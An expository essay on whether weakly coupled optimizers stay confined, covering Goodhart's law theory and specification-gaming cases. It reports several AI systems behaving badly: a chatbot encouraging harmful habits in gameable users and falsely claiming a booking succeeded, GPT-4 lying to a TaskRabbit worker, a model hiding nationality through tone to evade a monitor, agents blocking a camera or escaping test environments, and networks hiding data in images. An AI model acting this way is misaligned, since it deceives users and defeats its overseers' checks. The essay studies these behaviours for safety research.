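*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the best-known statement of this worry. It describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which would probably knock over a vase in its path. More generally, it argues that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment might cause major disruption elsewhere "if doing so provides even a tiny advantage for the task at hand".

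The disruption can be much larger than the advantage because only the advantage counts towards the score. In the heating model, a degree in room B is worth 5 points to the controller, and the formula has no term for how that degree affects the people in B. If going around the vase takes half a second longer, the shorter route earns more reward whether the vase is cheap or priceless.

But a tiny advantage is enough to make a planner use a weak link only if the planner finds it and it outweighs the effort of obtaining it. Knocking over a vase takes no extra planning, since the robot does it by going straight ahead. Warming room B takes hours of computing, which might outweigh the benefit. The argument is therefore stronger for damage that a planner causes in its ordinary work than for damage that requires separate effort.

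One remedy, discussed by Amodei and colleagues, is to penalize changes to the environment. If the controller loses p points for each degree it changes B's temperature, the outside return becomes (5 − p)ε points per hour. When p is above 5, this is negative for every ε above zero, so the designer doesn't need to know how strong the link is. But it is hard to define which changes to penalize. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for any departure from the starting state would also resist changes caused by other people or by nature. A heating controller with this penalty might try to cancel the effect of a tenant in B opening a window.

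### The best of many candidates

A planner may generate many candidate plans and keep the highest-scoring one, instead of deciding how to divide its effort. Suppose a plan's score is X + εY, where X is its quality inside the domain, Y is its effect outside the domain, and ε is 0.1 points per unit of Y. Suppose also that X and Y are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

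If X and Y both have a standard normal distribution, choosing the best of a million candidates raises X by about 4.8 standard deviations on average and Y by about 0.48. Choosing the best of a billion raises Y by only about 0.6. The planner would need roughly 10^200 candidates to raise Y by three standard deviations, so in practice the link stays unimportant.

Now suppose Y has a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so the chance that Y exceeds y is 1/y² for every y above 1. This makes very large values far more common. Among n candidates, the largest Y is typically about √n, while the largest X averages less than √(2 ln n).

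| Number of candidates | Average largest X | 0.1 × typical largest Y, normal | 0.1 × typical largest Y, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 100 |

The outside term matches the inside one at about 1,000 candidates and dominates beyond that. With a million candidates, the winner almost always has an extreme Y, and its average X is about 0.03, hardly better than a random plan's. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the crossing point to about 200,000 candidates. These figures assume that effects this large are physically possible, which the limits on pushing through a link may rule out.

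### When Goodhart's law is catastrophic

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, studied it with the same kind of sum, treating a score as the true goal plus an independent error. They explain the difference between the two cases by how much rarer values become with each extra unit. Among normal draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred are at least five above it. A very high sum is therefore much more likely to combine moderate amounts of both terms than to come from an extreme value of one. When the tails are heavy, the chance of going one unit further rises as values get larger, and a very high sum usually comes from one extreme term.

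*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves precise versions for a process that keeps only candidates above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. For the score X + εY, the first result assumes that X and Y are independent, that X has a finite average, and that the outside term is "subexponential" (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), with a tail heavier than that of X by more than a linear factor. The average X of the surviving candidates then returns to what it was before any selection. If instead the outside term's tail is so light that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance of exceeding t as t grows, and X has no upper limit, the average X of the survivors grows without bound.

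Multiplying Y by a smaller ε changes none of these conditions, as long as ε stays above zero. So with heavy tails, a weaker link delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

These theorems concern whether the planner still does its task well, not whether it stays confined. In the normal case, the planner does its task very well, but Y also drifts upwards. If the tolerance is half a standard deviation of Y, the winner's Y exceeds it on average once there are a little over two million candidates.

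Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the assumption of independence is doubtful. They expect more ambitious plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post added that a proxy may be accurate in ordinary situations but fail in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with many more artificial faces than real ones.

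Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the effect of optimizing a score depends heavily on how the goal and the error are related. If the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, optimizing the score keeps improving the goal regardless of their correlation. Weakly linked normal variables easily meet this condition. But the paper also constructs a case where the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal, and in that case optimization drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "strong" when further optimization harms the goal in this way and "weak" when it is merely useless.

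Light tails don't guarantee success either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, X is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when X lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from candidates with X in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average X as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, X stops improving. If the error's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 2, the highest scores would again come from the highest X, so a weak link protects the task in this example.

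Correlation between X and Y can also affect Y more than the link does. Suppose ε is zero, so that the score is X alone, but X and Y have a correlation of −0.5 because good plans for room A tend to leave room B worse off. Choosing the best of a million plans then lowers Y by about 2.4 standard deviations on average, five times the shift that the link with ε at 0.1 produced when X and Y were independent. This shift is a side effect, like the broken vase. It does not raise the score, and removing Y from the score does not prevent it.

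### Attributes the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts from shared resources instead of random candidates. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot optimizes a score that includes only some of them. A constraint limits all the attributes together, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

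They first prove that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, so the state wouldn't be final. The proof works at any rate of exchange above zero. Suppose rooms A and B share a fuel ration, the controller's score keeps rising with A's temperature, and cooling B by ten degrees saves only enough fuel to warm A by a hundredth of a degree. The controller would still let B cool as far as it can. With a weaker exchange, the people in B lose more warmth for each degree A gains.

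A low value for an omitted attribute isn't necessarily a disaster, since the person may gain more than they lose. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up below any chosen level of utility, however low:

- The person's utility and the robot's score both rise strictly with every attribute they include, and more of any attribute uses up more of the shared resource.
- A large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level.
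- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot carries its optimization to the limit.

A heating controller that reaches its maximum score at 21 degrees doesn't meet the first condition, because more heat in A beyond that point doesn't raise its score. A controller that is penalized for computing may not meet the last one, since it stops when the remaining gains are smaller than the penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute fixed, and its score values the others as the person does, any gain in score also benefits the person. The theorem is about what happens eventually. In their example, a content recommender optimizes advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but ignores diversity and community well-being, and total utility rises at first and falls only later.

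A proxy can include everything people care about and still be too simple. Neth (2026) makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which sets out conditions under which maximizing a proxy is harmful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes it up. In one of the paper's examples, a restaurant's planner values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The paper proves that if some efficient state (one where no attribute can rise without another falling) is no better than a given level, then some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome no better than that level.

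In a related model, Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can agree with human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible state in the limit of optimization. Their proof adds a thin spike to the score at that state. They emphasize that their results don't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and they call the one in the proof "not particularly natural". These theorems therefore don't show that every small error in a score ends in catastrophe, just as a link being nonzero doesn't mean a planner can use it.

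### Tests of stronger optimization

People can measure the tail of a real score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did so indirectly in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of the large model's judgements. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked them with the large one.

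They measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence K, which is how far the optimized system's probabilities for different answers have moved from the original ones. With M comparisons in the training data, the improvement according to the large model grew roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. So once K passes about log M, more optimization pressure brings little improvement and may cause a decline. Choosing the best of n answers gives a K of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 12.8 for a million answers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles choosing among normal draws with noisy information about which are larger. This is evidence for the light-tailed case, at least for the quality of single answers. The experiment did not measure effects outside a task domain, and those effects could have a different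 tail.

Kwa and colleagues looked at the tails directly, in two smaller open reward models. The rewards for tens of thousands of text sequences were mostly close to normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards also found no gains large enough to suggest a heavy tail, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Yet Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing against small reward models for too long lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error depends on quality, so that answers with large errors tend to be bad.

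Researchers disagree about how general that decline is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes improvement followed by decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists other possibilities, including steady improvement, and points out that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Likewise, a link matters only if it changes which plan ranks first.

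### Systems that don't maximize anything

The break-even model assumes a planner that compares the return on every use of its effort, but a trained system may not do this. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, which may leave it with habits that scored well in the past but no general tendency to look for higher scores. Thomas and Kwa similarly warn that their own model, a simple selection of high scores, leaves out many biases of the training procedure. A heating controller with fixed habits might run for 1,000 hours without considering room B, in which case the 53-hour figure could not be used to predict its behavior.

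The selection model assumes much less. Wahi notes that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make exploitation of a flaw in the score common, even if the optimizer doesn't represent the flaw. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly treats the gap between score and true quality as a property of the score, whatever the optimizer intends. Engineers or a training process selecting among many controllers may therefore favour one that keeps room B warm, even if no controller plans to do so. Side effects that accompany good work don't require a maximizer either, as the negative correlation between X and Y showed.

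But selection can favour using the link only if some candidate already uses it and the advantage is large enough to detect. Suppose two controllers differ by 0.05 points per run, and each one's score varies by about one point from run to run. Engineers would need about 3,200 runs of each controller for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the link were ten times weaker and the difference were 0.005 points, they would need about 320,000 runs of each. In the heating model, a perfect maximizer needs only 23 more hours when the link is ten times weaker, but a noisy selection process needs a hundred times as many runs. Engineers who test each controller a few thousand times would probably miss the weaker link's advantage, but they could detect it with a million runs of each.

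## Cases where optimizers used links their designers had ignored

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that, after about 250,000 trials, came to depend on parts of the chip with no wired route to its output. A computer generated circuit designs, tested each one on a real chip and bred new designs from those that scored best, with 50 designs in each of 5,000 generations.

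In this experiment and several later ones, an optimizer used a link that the usual description of its system left out. Some of these links were weak, like the wall between rooms A and B. Others were overlooked, meaning strong but missing from the designers' description, like an air duct that isn't on the floor plan. The rest were open, like a door that nobody shut. Only the weak links directly test the argument for confinement, because that argument starts from weak coupling.

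### Links through hardware

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. He limited the search to a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, where 1,800 bits specified a design. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and zero for the other. It had no clock or timing components. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long. Thompson reports that many people thought the task impossible, but by about generation 4,100 the best circuit did it without visible error.

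Thompson then traced every wired route to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on one. To see which cells mattered, he fixed their outputs at constant values one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. The circuit needed 32 cells, and some had no wired route to the output. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which, or measure the strength of the influence.

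The links seem to have varied in strength. Fixing one of the unconnected cells near the top left caused only stray pulses or a short delay in the output. Fixing the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbour used that cell's output. Fixing some cells in the top left corner individually caused losses too small for Thompson to measure, but the loss became noticeable once he had fixed them all. Someone who tested these links one at a time could therefore have judged each of them negligible.

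At least some of these links were therefore weak, and the circuit used them. But they ran between cells that Thompson had given to the search, and nothing outside that corner of the chip changed. Engineers also normally break a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, which makes it nearly decomposable. Thompson deliberately dropped those restrictions to see what the silicon could do without them. The search had no model of electromagnetism.

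The circuit was somewhat fragile as a result. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although a different design from the same population was almost perfect there. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range the chip had been through during the search, but made errors when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows.

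In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell described a similar search that used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, running at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

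Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. Each test took 20 samples over two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough for that long to score well. Bird and Layzell don't say how many circuits did this.

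The experimenters had not accounted for the laboratory's radio waves. The link was weak, since the signals reached only 10 to 50 millivolts even at the circuit's output, while every successful oscillator produced at least 100 millivolts. The computers affected the circuit but were not reported to be affected by it, so the circuit would count as confined under any reasonable limit on its outside effects. Other circuits had the same one-way dependence on their surroundings. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to zero volts, and some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

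### Links inside software

Most such stories circulate only as laboratory anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 of them, 16 of which the researchers involved had not documented before. In several, an optimizer found a route through software that the designers had ignored.

One case, from 2017, involves CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked real and reconstructions that matched the original photographs. The set-up depended on ordinary-looking maps containing only what maps show, but the first network hid the detail that maps leave out in faint pixel noise, and the second network read it back. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although the same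 area of the map looked plain grey.

The noise was faint to a human eye, but the second network received the pixel values as numbers. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can hold about 24 kilobytes of hidden data if each value carries one bit. Encoding a bit by moving a value one level changes it by about 0.4 per cent of its range, which nobody would notice. So the link was strong, and people overlooked it because they judged the maps by eye. Training also adjusted both networks to reduce the same error, so the second network learned to use the data the first one hid. A planner sending hidden signals to somebody who isn't looking for them has no such advantage.

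A system called ACES had a similar flaw in 2024. One language model wrote programming puzzles, and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In a run that began with only three example puzzles, the first model added comments listing skills that its code didn't use, and the second model copied them into its labels. The comments were another strong link that the researchers had overlooked, and they removed it by showing the labelling model only the code.

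In a 2020 experiment, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world of boxes, ramps and movable walls. In early versions, the playing area had no edges, so the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it.

The agents went on to exploit the simulator's physics. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelters, which was possible because an agent could push itself along whether or not it was standing on the ground. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle went through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. The designers had overlooked both links, though neither was weak. Averaging over random pushes would probably have suggested that the ramp link was tiny, because very few of them would have sent a ramp through the wall,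 but the hiders could choose the angle that did.

Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one unit. Their rewards rose because they had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the training software let them command their units. Outside it, the game's built-in program took over and fought competently on their behalf. The researchers had assumed that rising rewards meant the agents were fighting better. There was an open link between a unit's position and what controlled it, and a small movement across the boundary transferred control completely, much as a thermostat's small signal can start a 3,000-watt cooling unit. The researchers changed the software so that the built-in program could no longer step in.

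In 2018, by contrast, a controller learned to use a link that existed only in its training simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom, and then trained a small controller entirely inside those predictions. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving that way has no such effect in the real game, so policies that rely on it fail there. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that they had given the controller access to the predicting network's internal state, which made it easier to steer the predictions into error.

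During training, the controller's movements had a strong, overlooked link to the predicting network's mistakes, but in the game itself those movements had zero coupling to the fireballs. A planner with a flawed model may therefore put its effort into a link that doesn't exist, in which case its plan fails.

### Links through people and future data

A person who scores an optimizer's work can also become a link. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judgements were an open link, because the researchers meant them to guide the training, but the researchers had overlooked how little a person can tell about depth from a single camera.

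Judgements of this kind affect later training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the more general case in which a learner's outputs change the data it will receive later, which machine learning usually assumes doesn't happen. But a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving some of them away.

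Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They built two small tests of whether incentives stay hidden. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction of both for the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all uncertainty about the first number at the next step.

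In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −0.5. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect.

Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed with population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements. In the game, a learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gets 0.5 once, then −0.5 at every later step, while steady cooperators get 0. If the comparison comes some steps after the switch, the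 cooperators score higher and the training copies them. This happened even though no learner planned ahead, because the comparison included the effects of earlier moves.

Krueger and colleagues also found failures without a population. Q-learning, a standard method, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Its estimate of the benefit of cooperating now included the benefit of having just cooperated, because the two usually occurred together. But these runs began from a particular state, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the method always learned to defect.

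The links in the two tests were strong, because a single prediction or move determined what happened next. The third experiment, a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article, used much weaker links. Whenever the recommender put a topic at the top of a reader's page, the simulation raised that reader type's interest in the topic by 0.003, then rescaled the type's interests so that their squares added up to one. An interest that started at 0 would reach about 0.29 after 100 showings and about 0.995 after 1,000. A reader type's loyalty to the service also changed, by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.

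In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. A more accurate recommender might change its readers more anyway, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. Below 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training changed their readers less than ordinarily trained ones did, and above 60 per cent they changed them more. The extra use of the link therefore appeared only in recommenders that already did the task fairly well.

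Krueger and colleagues call this simulation an "extremely crude representation of reality". Its readers change no matter what the recommender does, so the result concerns how much more they change than under ordinary training. The researchers found this increase only when the mix of readers could change faster than the readers' interests and the simulation began with roughly equal numbers of each type of reader.

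*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) later tested a language model instead of a recommender. The researchers took the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which its makers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on approval ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told the model about problems such as gambling or heavy drinking. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they would approve of answers that encouraged the harmful habit.

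Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Descriptions that came with the messages portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the model could tell the two groups apart. According to Williams and colleagues, the result didn't depend on telling the model these users were gullible.

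The 2 per cent figure is the share of users who are gameable, not the strength of the coupling. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gains one point of approval from a gameable user and loses one point from anybody else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation. A model that encouraged only the gameable users would gain an average of just 0.02, but it would gain a full point in each conversation with one of them. Because training adjusts the model on individual conversations, the model can learn to encourage the habit in response to whatever distinguishes those users.

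This link was open, since the developers in this scenario deliberately train on approval. It was strong for the few people who could be manipulated and looked weak only in averages over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent gameable users.

Another of their settings shows that blocking one exploit may leave another available. A user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter dishonest conversations out of the training data, the original model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

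All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to appear. They tested the split between gameable and other users only in the therapy setting. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps, although they had expected longer horizons to make manipulation worse. Training on user feedback also made problematic behaviour much more common in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

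Sometimes the testers themselves provide a model's link to other people. In a safety test of the language model GPT-4, the model got a worker on the hiring website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model came up with the lie itself, but a researcher had suggested hiring somebody and relayed the messages between them.

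In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents under test had reached the computer systems of outside organisations. A working network connection delivers commands at full strength to any machine that will accept them, however unlikely its use seemed to the people running the test. Such incidents are therefore good evidence that a test was less closed than its designers believed, but they don't help much in judging what a planner can do through a link that is actually weak.

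### Reports chosen for surprise

Since only outgoing influence counts against confinement, the table gives the direction of each link as well as its kind.

| Case | Kind of link | Where the influence went | Did anyone know its strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved circuit | Weak for some cells | Between cells given to the search | No |
| Evolved radio | Weak | From the laboratory into the circuit | No |
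| Image translator | Overlooked | From one network to the other | No |
| Hide-and-seek, area without edges | Open | Out of the intended area | Nothing limited it |
| Hide-and-seek, physics flaws | Overlooked | Inside the area, and out through its wall | No |
| StarCraft agents | Open | Into the game's built-in program | Yes, a complete handover |
| Learned world model | Overlooked in the model, absent from the game | Into the predicting network | No |
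| News recommender | Weak | Out to readers, and back as data | Yes, set by the researchers |
| Chatbot and gameable users | Open | Out to users, and back as ratings | Only the share of users |

Only the recommender case has a weak outward link of known strength, and it is a simulation that its creators describe as crude. The physical experiments are the best evidence that selection can use weak links, but those links didn't carry influence out of the domain. Where agents did get out of an area, they used links that were open or overlooked.

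These cases don't show how often optimizers use links their designers ignored. Researchers report optimizers that surprised them, and rarely write up the ones that did their task in the expected way. Suppose they report one in ten cases where an optimizer uses an ignored link, and one in 10,000 where it doesn't. If optimizers use such links in 1 per cent of all projects, about 91 per cent of the published reports will describe one that did. If they use them in 10 per cent, that share rises only to about 99 per cent, so a reader of the reports could hardly tell the two situations apart.

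Dharna and colleagues describe their collection as curated and don't offer it as a sample, but they conclude that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox, "it will do so". Their anecdotes support the claim that such a system can do this, and perhaps that it often does. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues contradict the claim that it always will, because ordinary learners almost never used a link that was strong, always available and rewarding in the long run. Bird and Layzell's ten successful runs also show that an optimizer may do what its designers asked even when its surroundings offer a shortcut.

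A clean record can also mislead if the optimizers behind it were weak. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers set agents the task of finding a character called the Oracle several levels down. One agent achieved an unprecedented success rate of 40 per cent while staying on the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, and the scoring software counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one. Earlier methods had never found this loophole in years of tests on the same task. The researchers suspected that their agent explored more thoroughly because it learned from a language model's judgments of progress.

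To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose a set of tasks in advance, give each one a link of known strength, run the same optimizers on all of them and publish every run. The two small tests by Krueger and colleagues come closest, since they compare several learning methods on the same link and count the failures. But the link is strong in both tests, so they can't show how quickly failures become rarer as a link weakens.

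## When a weak link does keep a planner inside

The ordinary learners that Krueger and colleagues tested almost always left a strong link alone because their training gave no credit for later rewards. So a planner may ignore a link for reasons unrelated to the link's strength. The case for confinement is strongest when it combines such reasons with a limit on what the planner can send through the link.

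### Only legal moves

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in a paper on "basic AI drives" that even a chess program might seek more computing power or harm its opponents if that helped it win. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post by Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, replies that people define the space a chess program searches, and that the program's goals have meaning only within that space. The program ranks only legal moves, so drugging the opponent is never among its options. More computing power lets it search further ahead, but still only through legal moves.

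The post concedes that a wider search space would change the conclusion. For example, if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants were taught chess, it would be unsurprising if it killed its opponent. The argument therefore depends on what the planner represents and what it can choose.

The chess-program argument doesn't depend on weak coupling. If an electrician wired a chess computer so that every bishop move opened all the windows in the building, the board and the building would be strongly coupled, but the program would play exactly as before because nothing in its search represents a window. It would still open the windows despite having no incentive to, so the argument rules out only the deliberate use of a link.

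Training can also let effects outside the game influence a program that makes only legal moves. If the cold made opponents resign, and the programmers trained the program on the results of its games, it would come to overvalue bishop moves. Something similar could happen if the programmers forget to cap the memory used by the search. When memory runs out, the operating system may close another program, which leaves the chess program more room to search. If training adjusts how widely the program searches according to how many games it wins, the program may come to use up the memory early in the game. A cap on memory would prevent this, since the rules of chess don't limit memory use.

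The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* bases a similar argument on training instead of search. A chess program doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes, look for extra games to win, or react when its opponent makes an illegal move. Many possible goals would produce the same play on the board, and only a few of them would amount to "trying to win" in the wider world. Training on legal positions cannot pick out those few, and any part of the network that modelled the wider world would be wasted.

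A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that chess systems do pursue goals, and are safe because they have very few possible actions. An engineer can list every output in advance and check whether any is dangerous. There are only 4,032 ways to choose a starting square and a different destination on a chessboard. A 100-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10^400 forms, which is too many to check. The same person guessed that most theorem provers are safe even under heavy optimization, but thought this depends on how people build them.

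The post's author then rejected the number of possible outputs as the test. A language model trained to play chess can write anything, but the author doubted that this training would give it a desire to win, since nothing in the training rewards one. Another commenter compared what the systems have had a chance to learn. The Go program AlphaGo learns almost nothing about its opponent beyond the moves on the board, while language models learn from text full of information about people.

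A short list of outputs helps only if the engineer knows what each one does. A controller with two buttons, one to open a dam's gates and one to close them, has far fewer outputs than a chess program but could flood a valley. Narrow training affects what a system is likely to try, but doesn't limit what it could do. Chess programs have both a short list of outputs and narrow training, and their moves normally only change a board.

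### Benefits too small for training to find

A weak link may also be useless to a training process because its benefit disappears in the noise. Suppose training adjusts one number, w, which is the strength of a heating controller's habit of keeping room B warm. Each step moves w by a small consistent amount g, because the habit helps a little, and by a random amount with standard deviation σ, because the weather and other accidents affect the score. After T steps,

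consistent part = g × T

typical random part = σ × √T

The two are equal after (σ/g)² steps. If σ is 1,000 times g, that takes a million steps. If the link is ten times weaker and g shrinks in proportion, it takes 100 million.

Many training methods also shrink every number in a network slightly at each step. If each step removes a fraction λ of w, the consistent part levels off at g/λ and the random part at about σ/√(2λ). The consistent part then never overtakes the random part if

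g < σ × √(λ/2)

When λ is 0.0001, this noise floor is about 0.7 per cent of σ. Below it, longer training doesn't help, and a controller with the habit probably has it by chance.

Chance can still produce the habit. With g at zero, about half of all controllers trained this way would end up with a positive w, though usually a small one. The noise floor removes a systematic push towards using the link, which is valuable if the worry is that training will strengthen the habit year after year.

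Engineers may lower the floor without meaning to. It took 3,200 runs of each controller to tell apart the two that differed by 0.05 points per run. If the engineers test both on the same recorded weather, most of the noise is common to both and cancels. With a correlation of 0.99 between the paired scores, 32 runs of each are enough. This is good engineering practice, but it also means selection can find weak links with a hundredth as many runs.

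The floor also doesn't apply to a planner that can calculate the benefit. A controller with an accurate model of the wall can predict that warming room B will gain it a ten-thousandth of a point, and rank its plans accordingly, without having observed the gain in its scores. But it needs a good estimate of ε, and if it learns ε from noisy temperature readings, that noise will limit the estimate's accuracy.

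### No credit for later effects

Designers can also remove the incentive directly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of doing this at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions for the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA, each action counts only for

immediate reward + approval

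where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The system can still learn to take steps that pay off in the future, but only steps that the overseer expects to pay off.

MONA is meant to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want by combining steps that would not be enough on their own. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

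In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The researchers had told the model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training would have something to improve, and they think this affected how it explored.

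In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

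The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon blocked the camera and scored with both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The links in these environments were strong. The tests determined what the code had to do, and the rewritten application was the only information the model had. MONA worked because the earlier step received no credit for its effect on the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this more generally: at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. In the heating example, warming room B this hour would save heat in room A in later hours. A controller trained hour by hour would get no credit for that saving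 unless the overseer approved of warming B.

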